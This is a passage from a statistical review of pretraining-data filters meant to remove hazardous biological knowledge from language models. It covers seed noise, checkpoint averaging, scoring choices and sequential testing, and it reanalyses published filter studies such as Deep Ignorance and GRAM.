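Extra branches reduce only the second term. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) therefore uses a run from one starting seed as the unit of replication. It treats checkpoints and branches from the same run as repeated measurements, and either fits a separate baseline for each source run or groups the errors by source run. Counting ten branches as ten independent runs would make the interval too narrow.

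Branching can't test a filter that applies from the start of training. By the time the branches split, the shared trunk has already trained on 90% of the hazardous documents, so the comparison would show only the effect of removing the last 10%. Training a separate trunk for each filter would solve this, but random differences between the trunks would then affect the comparison.

The method does suit filters applied late in training. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes the general procedure of restarting from a checkpoint, editing the batches that follow, and training again. O'Brien and colleagues used a separate final stage of 50 billion tokens. A developer could test whether filtering that stage matters by starting the filtered and unfiltered variants from the same trunk. Much of the random variation from the trunk would cancel when the two are compared. Repeating the experiment on a second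 trunk would show whether the result depends on the first.

Another way to save compute is to run several experiments in one model. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) proposes this for pretraining experiments that do not affect each other. For hazard filters, one model could train without the text on viruses and a second without the text on bacteria. Each would serve as the other's control, and a run that was better or worse at everything would not bias the comparison. This would not work for two versions of the same virus filter, since each model can train on the output of only one. The design would also underestimate the effect of filtering if removing text about viruses made a model worse at questions about bacteria.

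### What the last checkpoints reveal about noise

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman and colleagues looked for a less compute-intensive way to identify noisy tests. They studied the usual method of choosing a training corpus, where a developer trains a small model on each candidate and picks the corpus whose model scores best. They measured *decision accuracy*, the share of corpus pairs that small and large models rank in the same order, using the 300 possible pairs of the 25 corpora from *DataDecide*.

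Heineman and colleagues define a test's noise as the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by the average score. The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models, also divided by the average. The *signal-to-noise ratio* explained 63% of the differences in decision accuracy between tests, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well.

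This measure uses variation between checkpoints in place of variation between seeds. The team justifies this with its twenty 1-billion-parameter runs, in which checkpoint noise explained most of the variation in seed noise across tests (an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order).

A high R² between checkpoint noise and seed noise shows that the same tests are noisy by both measures, but not that the two kinds of noise are equally large. The R² would be the same if seed noise were twice the checkpoint noise on every test. Checkpoints can help a developer choose between tests, but calculating how many runs an experiment needs still requires some repeated runs.

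Estimating checkpoint noise takes more than a few checkpoints. In a 7-billion-parameter model, five checkpoints gave only a rough estimate, while 20 gave one within 20% of the 30-checkpoint value for most tests.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, used the method to choose its tests, measuring noise over the last 50 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter run. It replaced 1,000-question samples with full test sets where possible, and dropped yes-or-no tests such as BoolQ because models tended to switch between favouring one answer and favouring the other. A preference for one answer letter on WMDP could cause similar swings, and checking the last checkpoints would reveal them without extra training.

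### Averaging checkpoints

Developers can also average the scores of the last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. When Heineman and colleagues ranked corpora by their average result on 30 tests, averaging five checkpoints raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3%, a gain of about seven of the 300 pairs. Averaging only the small models' checkpoints raised it to 70.7%.

Averaging had a smaller and less consistent effect on individual tests. Decision accuracy rose from 92.4 to 94.0% on HellaSwag but fell from 90.0 to 89.3% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These results used a score based on probabilities. On ARC Challenge, scored by ordinary accuracy, averaging lowered decision accuracy from 82.9 to 82.0%.

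Averaging leaves seed noise untouched. If a run's long-term level varies between seeds and its score also fluctuates from checkpoint to checkpoint, the variance of an average over k checkpoints is roughly

V(seed) + V(checkpoint)/k.

Heineman and colleagues measured the first term in their twenty-run experiment. They averaged the last 20 checkpoints of each run before calculating the spread between seeds, and still found differences.

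Averaging over checkpoints helps most on tests whose scores fluctuate late in training. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* compared the final checkpoint with an average over six checkpoints for 12 combinations of model size and training data. Averaging never changed the sign of the estimated effect on general tests, but it did in six of the 12 cases on the grammar test BLiMP. In one of those six, an apparent gain of 2.9 points at the final checkpoint became a loss of 0.3 points after averaging.

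Those six checkpoints covered the second half of training. Averaging over a window that long could understate a filter's effect if the gap between filtered and unfiltered models is still growing. A short window near the end avoids most of this problem, but its checkpoints are more alike, so averaging them removes less noise.

Averaging the checkpoints' weights instead of their scores produces a single model to test. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) compares this method with a majority vote among 2 to 20 neighbouring checkpoints. The vote takes more computation because every checkpoint has to answer every question. *MaP* (2025) also averages weights, and treats noise in the weights separately from noise in the evaluation. Checkpoints from one run have weights similar enough to average, but averaging the weights of models from different seeds gave near-chance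 performance in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The models for both filters need the same averaging, since a merged model may score better than any of its checkpoints.

### Scoring the probability of the correct answer

Accuracy changes only when a model's preferred answer changes. Suppose a filter lowers the probability a model gives the correct answer from 2% to 1%, while a wrong option stays at 5%. The model is wrong both times, so its accuracy stays the same, but a continuous score based on the correct answer's probability reflects the lost knowledge.

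Heineman and colleagues used *bits per byte*, which is

−log₂(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes.

Lower bits per byte is better. In the example above, the filter raises bits per byte by one divided by the answer's length in bytes. The table compares accuracy-type scores with bits per byte for 1-billion-parameter models. Decision accuracy is for 150-million-parameter models predicting the ranking at 1 billion parameters.

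| Test | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 61.8 | 68.3% | 85.3% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Average of 30 tests | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the square of the ratio between noise and effect, so a threefold improvement in that ratio could cut the number about tenfold. A filter developer may not see that reduction, because the signal here is the gap between the best and worst of 25 corpora, many of which differ far more than two hazard filters do, and the noise is variation between checkpoints. Decision accuracy also uses the same score at both model sizes, so these results do not show that bits per byte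 in a small model predicts *accuracy* in a large one.

Continuous scores reduce the noise from guessing and from near-ties between answer options, but not the variation between seeds or the uncertainty from testing a limited set of questions. They also measure something slightly different from accuracy. A filter that makes a model worse at predicting scientific prose in general will lower the probability of correct and incorrect answers alike, and the resulting rise in bits per byte will look like a loss of hazardous knowledge.

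Better text prediction does not always mean better test results. Gao and colleagues trained one model on 240 billion tokens in the usual way and another on 160 billion tokens labelled with their web addresses. The first predicted text better, with a perplexity of 12.9 compared with 13.3, but both averaged 56.7% on the ten tests.

One remedy is to divide the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all four options, which largely cancels the effect of a general decline in fluency. Unlike bits per byte, this score also has a natural reference point of 25%. Clues such as answer length can still shift it, as they shift accuracy. A developer could compare filters using this score and still report accuracy, which is easier to interpret.

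### More questions, more runs or a larger model

Suppose a developer has 25,000 H100-hours, worth about $74,000 at $2.95 an hour, to compare one filter with no filter. The table shows what this budget buys, based on the training times that Gao and colleagues report. It assumes 80% power and a seed variance of 1 point at every size, estimated from the same runs. The last column gives the score that the unfiltered model would need for the experiment to detect a filter that halves that score's margin above chance.

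| Model | H100-hours per run | Runs per variant | Smallest detectable difference | Unfiltered score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M, 160 billion tokens | 776 | 16 | 1.0 points | 27.0% |
| 1.6B, 160 billion tokens | 1,536 | 8 | 1.5 points | 28.0% |
| 3B, 160 billion tokens | 3,085 | 4 | 2.4 points | 29.8% |
| 8B, 80 billion tokens | 3,905 | 3 | 3.1 points | 31.2% |

The smallest detectable difference is 2.4 times as large at 3 billion parameters as at 600 million, so the larger model is better only if the filter's effect grows by more than that. Effects have grown with model size in published work, but in the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained, the effect on viral loss was only about 1.4 times as large at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million. If hazard scores behaved the same way, the smaller models would be better.

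But hazard scores may grow much faster, because small models often score at chance. If an unfiltered 600-million-parameter model scores 25.5%, even a perfect filter can lower its score by only about half a point, which sixteen runs per variant would probably miss. The developer should first train one unfiltered model at each candidate size, then do the repeated runs at the smallest size where the model scores comfortably above the figure in the last column. The developer can then train a pair of larger models to check whether the effect persists.

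The seed variance may also differ between model sizes. *ReScraper* measured it only at the smallest size to save compute, so its estimate may not apply to the larger models in the paper.

Doubling an 868-question test reduces seed noise as much as doubling the number of runs if the spread between seeds comes mainly from runs getting different individual questions right. For the 1.6-billion-parameter models, doubling the runs would cost another $72,500, so adding 868 questions is cheaper if experts can write and check them for less than $84 each. If the spread comes mainly from some runs being better at everything, new questions won't reduce it.

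The new questions also have to be good. When Heineman and colleagues tested samples of different sizes, most of the improvement came from the first 1,000 questions or so. A test of about 30,000 questions generated by a language model was noisier than 300 questions from ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions. Using only the best 16 of MMLU's subject areas raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full test.

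Dropping noisy topics in the same way could make a hazard test more precise, but the developer has to choose which topics to drop using models from another experiment. Keeping the topics on which a new filter seems to work best would exaggerate its effect. A test with fewer topics also covers less of the hazardous knowledge that the filter is supposed to remove.

### Fitting one curve across several thresholds

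Developers often train a model at each of several thresholds of one classifier and then compare the models in pairs. A *dose-response fit* uses all the models together. The simplest version is a straight line,

hazard score = a + b × dose,

where the dose runs from 0 for no filter to 1 for the strictest filter. The slope b is then the total effect of going from one to the other.

The standard error of b is σ/√S, where S is the sum of the squared distances between each run's dose and the average dose. With six equally spaced doses and one run at each, S is 0.7 and the standard error is 1.20σ. Comparing only the two models at the ends gives 1.41σ. The scatter of the six points around the line also gives an estimate of σ, which is impossible to get from one pair of runs.

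A single test of the slope also avoids the correction for fifteen pairwise comparisons. With that correction, detecting a difference of Δ between the two ends takes about 29 × (σ/Δ)² runs per variant, while the slope test takes about 11 × (σ/Δ)². For a seed standard deviation of 1 point and a total effect of 2 points, the slope test takes about three runs per variant instead of eight.

This advantage applies only when the developer wants the whole curve. To find out only whether the strictest filter works, the developer should train just the strictest and unfiltered variants. Splitting thirty runs between those two gives a standard error of 0.37σ, compared with 0.53σ when the runs are spread over six thresholds. The curve is more useful for choosing a threshold, because the estimate at each point also uses runs from neighbouring thresholds, so one lucky run has less influence on the choice.

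The classifier's threshold is a poor measure of dose. In O'Brien and colleagues' final training stage, a threshold almost 50 times lower removed only about two and a half times as many documents. The share of hazardous documents removed, estimated from labelled examples, probably has a simpler relationship with the score. The developer should choose the measure of dose before seeing the results.

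A straight line will overstate the benefit of moderate filtering if the filter has almost no effect until it removes 90% of the relevant documents. A *monotone* fit is safer because it assumes only that a stricter filter never raises the hazard score, but its estimates are less precise. Repeating at least two of the doses helps to distinguish a badly fitting curve from seed noise.

Neither fit works for filters that use different methods, because such filters have no natural order. Chen and colleagues tested several thresholds for each classifier, so their experiment would suit one curve per classifier. The mathematics scores that rose at some thresholds and fell at others would then help measure the noise.

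### Adding runs until the answer is clear

A team could also start with a few runs and add more only if the result is uncertain. But testing after every addition and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the false positive rate. If the two filters are equally good, five evenly spaced tests give a false positive about 14% of the time, and ten about 19%.

The solution is to fix the schedule in advance and use a stricter threshold. If a developer plans to test after four runs per variant and, if necessary, again after eight, requiring a p-value below 0.029 at each test keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The table shows how this works when the seed variance is known to be 1 point.

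| True difference | Chance of stopping after four runs per variant | Average runs per variant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 7.9 |
| 1.5 points | 48% | 6.1 |
| 2 points | 74% | 5.0 |
| 3 points | 98% | 4.1 |

For a difference of 1.5 points, this plan has 81% power, compared with 85% for a single test after eight runs per variant. For a difference of 2 points, it saves an average of six runs in total, worth about $277,000 for models the size of O'Brien and colleagues'. The runs within each batch can train in parallel, but the second batch has to wait for the first.

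Developers who want to test after every new pair of runs need a rule that remains valid however often they look. One such rule averages the evidence over a range of possible differences. For n pairs, it declares a difference when

Z² ≥ (1 + 1/n) × ln(400 × (n + 1)),

where Z is the measured difference divided by its standard error. This requires a gap of between 3.0 and 3.2 standard errors for anything from 3 to 20 pairs, instead of the usual 1.96. The chance of ever declaring a false difference is at most 5%, provided that the seed variance is known. Small differences can take about twice as many runs to detect as they would in a fixed design, but large ones become clear after a few pairs.

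Stopping early exaggerates the effect, because a lucky first batch is more likely to end the experiment. In the two-stage plan, if the true difference is 1.5 points, the experiments that stop after four runs per variant measure an average difference of 2.1 points. A team that needs an accurate estimate of the filter's effect, not just evidence that it has one, should complete all the planned runs.

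## What the published filter studies can support

Most of the studies that tested hazard filters by training models did one run per filter variant. With one run each, they can reliably detect only differences that are about four times the seed variance or larger. The gaps between filtered and unfiltered models are often that large, but the gaps between different filters are usually much smaller.

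### Filtered against unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues compared one 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data with four trained on filtered data. They filtered the data for each of the two training stages with either the list of terms alone or the list followed by the classifier, which gives four combinations. The final stage's data contained more science and instructions.

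| Filter in first stage | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Cloze (1,076 questions) | MMLU | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 47.08% | 55.75% |
| List | List ("strong filter") | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 47.29% | 55.90% |
| List | List and classifier ("weak filter") | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 54.05% | 55.78% |
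| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 51.81% | 55.41% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 48.86% | 55.67% |

The error bars in O'Brien and colleagues' paper come from repeated attacks on the finished models. They ran each prompt-based attack three times and fine-tuned each model on hazardous text four times, twice by adjusting all the weights and twice by training a small add-on. For each filter, all the attacks started from the same trained model, so the error bars leave out variation between pretraining runs. The paper reports no repeated pretraining, and its ICLR 2026 version does not list this as a limitation.

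The strong filter lowered the multiple-choice score by 7.6 points and the cloze score by 11.9. If the two models' answers have a correlation of 0.5 and the run effect is 0.5 points, as estimated earlier from lettered MMLU, the standard errors of these differences are about 1.8 and 1.6 points. The effects are then 4.2 and 7.6 standard errors. With uncorrelated answers, they would still be 3.1 and 5.7.

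The multiple-choice gap would fall short of significance only if the seed variance were at least 2.7 points, and the cloze gap only if it were at least 4.3. The largest seed variance that Madaan and colleagues measured at 7 billion parameters was 2.0, on a test with only 100 questions.

A failed run is also an unlikely explanation, because it would probably have lowered every score, and all five models scored between 55.4% and 55.9% on HellaSwag. Less familiarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the filtered models' results either. When the team trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on another 98,764 multiple-choice examples, the gap between them barely changed, from 9.7 points to 9.8.

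The main weakness is that all four comparisons use the same unfiltered model. The team stopped training once that model passed 50% on the full biology test, and chose the text for the final training stage partly to raise this score. If the team made those choices after seeing results, the unfiltered score may be slightly too high. An error of a point or two would still leave most of the effect. One more unfiltered run would cost about $46,000 and improve all four comparisons.

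### The strong filter against the weak one

The two filters rank in opposite order on the two hazard tests. The strong filter's score was 1.4 points higher than the weak filter's on multiple choice and 2.3 points lower on cloze. These gaps are 0.8 and 1.5 standard errors, so neither is significant.

The multiple-choice gap is even smaller in another table in the paper, where the strong filter scores 34.68% and the weak one 33.87%, a difference of seven questions instead of twelve.

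The other two filtered models also differ only in the final stage, so they give a second comparison. Using the list alone in that stage again raised the multiple-choice score, this time by 1.5 points, and lowered the cloze score, by 0.6. Averaged over both comparisons, the multiple-choice score rose by 1.4 points and the cloze score fell by 1.4. With a seed standard deviation of 1 point, each average has a standard error of 1 point. The pattern could be real, but four runs are too few to tell.

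O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering with the list alone throughout gives the lowest hazard scores. Its average across the two tests is the lowest, but by only 0.5 points. A developer choosing between it and the next-lowest filter should treat them as tied on hazard scores.

Branching from a shared checkpoint, as described earlier, would test the difference fairly cheaply. The strong and weak filters are identical for the first 500 billion tokens, and the team released one checkpoint from the end of that stage, so the two models probably share it. Each repeat of the final stage from this checkpoint would take about 1,400 H100-hours, or $4,200. Five repeats for each filter would cost about $42,000, less than one complete run. They could detect a difference of about 2 points if the final stage alone produced one point of seed variance.

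### Whether the filters left other abilities intact

The evidence on retained abilities is weaker than the evidence on hazardous knowledge, partly because the paper gives two sets of scores for the unfiltered model. That model scores 47.08% on LAMBADA in one table and 51.87% in another. The weak-filter model scores 54.05% and 54.10% in the same two tables, so a change in the test settings seems unlikely. The team may have tested two different unfiltered models.

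If so, the paper accidentally includes a repeat run. The two unfiltered hazard scores, 42.97% and 43.55%, differ by only 0.6 points, which suggests modest seed variance, though two runs are too few to estimate it well.

The choice between the two sets matters more for general ability. Averaged over MMLU, LAMBADA, HellaSwag and PIQA, the unfiltered model scored 56.05% in one set and 57.34% in the other. The strong filter's average was 55.53%. Compared with the first unfiltered score, the strong filter lowered the average by 0.5 points and the weak filter raised it by 1.8. Compared with the second, the strong filter lowered it by 1.8 points and the weak filter raised it by 0.5. Most of these changes come from LAMBADA, on which Allen-Zhu found differences of up to 4 points between seeds.

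MMLU also fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter, or by 2.5 points compared with the other unfiltered score. If the seed variance is 0.5 points, either drop would be larger than the usual noise between two runs. Some of the drop may be intended, since MMLU includes virology questions. The results rule out large, general damage, but one run per filter can't show that abilities are unchanged to within a point or two.

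### Token-level filtering and the trend across model sizes

Rathi and Radford tested a filter that removes individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a web page can lose one medical sentence and keep the rest. They either hid the medical tokens from the model (*removal*) or let the model read them without learning to predict them (*loss masking*). They compared both methods with document filtering and with no filter, at six model sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

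The paper's main results appear to rest on one pretraining run for each method and size. It used three seeds for refusal training, a later stage in which models learned to decline medical questions. Afterwards, the model trained with token removal refused such questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. The three seeds repeat only the refusal training, so any peculiarity of the pretrained model affects the results from all three, as with the repeated attacks in *Deep Ignorance*.

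The main measure was loss on medical papers, converted into a *compute slowdown*. A slowdown of 30 means an unfiltered model could reach the filtered model's loss with a thirtieth of the compute. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal.

Seed noise has little effect on numbers this large. Suppose loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a typical value for language models, and is about 3 nats. The expected difference between two seeds used to assess the protein models, 0.012 nats, would then change the slowdown by about 8%. Noise ten times as large would change it by a factor of about 2.2.

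The exact slowdown figure of 7,000 is also less certain because it seems to require extending the unfiltered curve to models smaller than any in the series. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size, and their largest model used nearly 900 times as much compute as their smallest.

The slowdown also grew with model size. As with the protein models, each size has its own runs, so a consistent trend across sizes can partly replace repeated runs at one size. If token and document filtering were equally good, token filtering would do better at all six sizes only one time in 64.

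Suppose the logarithm of the slowdown rises linearly with the logarithm of model size, and the noise is the same at every size. A line fitted to the existing runs at all six sizes then estimates the slowdown at 1.8 billion parameters about as precisely as an average of two separate comparisons at that size. The five smaller models in each series together need only about 42% of the compute of the largest. The scatter around the line also gives an estimate of the noise, with four degrees of freedom.

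This works only if the trend is a straight line. If the effect levels off or grows faster in larger models, a straight-line fit gives a precise but wrong answer. The runs at different sizes also share a classifier, hyperparameter rules and test documents, so an error in any of those would affect the whole series. And the trend doesn't show how much a newly trained 1.8-billion-parameter model might differ from the one in the paper.

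A second set of runs supports the preference for token filtering. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with between 3% and 50% of tokens removed. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently reduced biology ability less. They trained a separate model for each removal level, so a single lucky run can't explain the pattern.

The multiple-choice results have no such support. Rathi and Radford tried medical tests on smaller models, but even the unfiltered ones scored too poorly to show any effect of filtering, so they used these tests only on the 1.8-billion-parameter models. On two medical examinations, the filtered models scored around chance. This agrees with the loss results, but the scores alone are poor evidence that one filter is better than another, because a better filter could not lower them much further.

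### A study with repeated filtered runs

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained their filtered models with several seeds. The paper is about GRAM, a method that stores specialised knowledge in separate modules of one model so that a developer can switch off a module along with its knowledge. The filtered models are the standard that GRAM is meant to match.

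They score each filtered model by its *compute ratio*, the fraction of its training that the unfiltered model needed to reach the filtered model's loss. A ratio of 1 means the two models are equally good, and a lower ratio on a removed subject means the filter worked better.

In their smallest experiment, they trained 26-million-parameter models on children's stories and filtered out topics such as encounters with aliens. They used three seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the data order. Filtering gave a ratio of 0.780 (published error 0.009) on removed topics and 0.962 (error 0.024) on topics the models were supposed to keep.

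The reduction of 0.22 on removed topics is far larger than the noise. The filtered models' error of 0.009 is small partly because each seed's result averages five models filtered in different ways. The unfiltered baseline has only one model per seed, so its error could be √5 times as large, or 0.020. Even with that larger baseline error, the reduction is about ten times the combined error.

Three seeds provide less conclusive evidence that GRAM matches filtering. GRAM's ratio on removed topics was 0.766, with an error of 0.017. If the published errors are the half-widths of the paper's 90% intervals, the difference between the methods is roughly −0.014 ± 0.019, which would support equivalence within about 0.035. On the main body of stories, the corresponding interval runs from about −0.06 to +0.01, so GRAM could still be noticeably worse there.

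The same number of seeds was plenty when the methods differed more. In an experiment with 400-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues hid the subject labels for half the training data. Filtering can't remove unlabelled text, and its ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85 ± 0.01, compared with 0.60 ± 0.01 for GRAM.

The researchers also trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as specialised subjects. As model size increased, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects. They used three seeds at each size below 2 billion parameters, but only one each at 2 and 5 billion. The results closest to commercial scale therefore have no error bars, and support for the trend at those sizes depends on the smaller models.

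This experiment also contains an error that more seeds would not have revealed. Large training runs often add up the gradients from several small batches before updating the weights. Each update to the unfiltered models mixed general and specialised text, but below 5 billion parameters, each update to all the other models, including the filtered ones, used only one kind of text.

Roland and colleagues later tested the effect of this difference on 200-million-parameter models. On the specialised subject it was supposed to learn, an unfiltered model trained with unmixed updates had a ratio of 0.76, compared with 1.00 for one trained with mixed updates. That test used one seed, but the gap is much larger than the seed noise in the stories experiment. At the smaller sizes, some of the harm that filtering seems to do to retained specialised knowledge could therefore come from the batches. The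 results for removed subjects are more reliable, since a filtered model sees none of that text however its batches are arranged.

The trend across model sizes exposed the problem. At 5 billion parameters, where every model used mixed updates, GRAM's score on retained virology jumped well above the trend. The researchers traced the jump to the change in batches and marked their guess at the correct value with a dotted line on their graph.

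### The case for single runs

Training one model per variant can be a sensible choice. O'Brien and colleagues had a limited budget and chose not to train a competitive model so they could run more filtering experiments. If filtering has a true effect of 7 points and the standard deviation across seeds is 1 point, a single pair of runs will detect the effect almost every time. Repeating that pair would have improved the estimate, but training models with other filters taught the team more about which parts of the pipeline mattered.

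Agreement across tests also supports these studies' findings, though it is weaker evidence than agreement across runs. The filtered models showed less hazardous knowledge on both the multiple-choice and cloze tests, so an unlucky choice of questions is an unlikely explanation. However, all the tests used the same trained models, so any run effect would be present in all the results. The fall in hazard scores while HellaSwag scores barely moved is more persuasive, because there is no obvious reason for seed noise to affect only the subject that the filter removed.

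The studies also partly replicate one another. Different teams used different filters, subjects and training data, and found that filtering reduced models' knowledge of the removed material. No single seed could produce that agreement. It is stronger evidence that filtering works than it is for any particular effect size, because teams may be less likely to publish filters that failed.

These arguments depend on the effect being large. They do not help a developer choose between two filters whose hazard scores differ by a point, or show that a filter reduces general ability by less than a point. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' results from five models show a clear effect of filtering but do not clearly show which filter is best.

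The table compares the main results. For accuracy, the noise estimate is the standard error of the difference between two single runs, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between their answers and a run effect of 0.5 points. For loss, it is the 0.012-nat reference value from small text models, converted to a compute slowdown for Rathi and Radford. For Roland and colleagues, it is the published error, widened to include the baseline. The last column is therefore a rough guide, and values below about 2 are compatible with no difference. The variant counts include the unfiltered variant.

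| Study and comparison | Model size | Filter variants | Runs per variant | Test | What the error bars measure | Effect | Effect divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter against none | 6.9B | 5 | 1 | 868 multiple-choice questions | Repeated attacks | −7.6 points | 4.2 |
| Same comparison | 6.9B | 5 | 1 | 1,076 cloze questions | Repeated attacks | −11.9 points | 7.6 |
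| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter against weak | 6.9B | 5 | 1 | 868 multiple-choice questions | Repeated attacks | +1.4 points | 0.8 |
| Same comparison | 6.9B | 5 | 1 | 1,076 cloze questions | Repeated attacks | −2.3 points | 1.5 |
| Rathi and Radford, document filter against none | 1.8B, in a series from 61M | 4 | Apparently 1 | Loss on medical papers | Three seeds, for refusal training only | 30-fold slowdown | About 40 |
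| Rathi and Radford, token removal against none | 1.8B, in a series from 61M | 4 | Apparently 1 | Loss on medical papers | Three seeds, for refusal training only | 7,000-fold slowdown | Over 100 |
| Roland and colleagues, filtered against unfiltered | 26M (other experiments up to 5B) | 6 | 3 (1 at 2B and 5B) | Loss on removed story topics | Variation between training runs | −0.22 in compute ratio | About 10 |
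| Chen and colleagues, small classifier against none | "Medium-sized" | 4, at several thresholds | 1 pair per threshold | WMDP, perhaps 1,700 questions | Unclear | −2.9 points | 2.1 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, all viral proteins removed | 8M | 5 | 1 | 5,161 viral sequences | Variation between proteins | +0.006 nats | 0.5 |
| Same comparison | 3B | 3 | 1 | 5,161 viral sequences | Variation between proteins | +0.173 nats | 15 |
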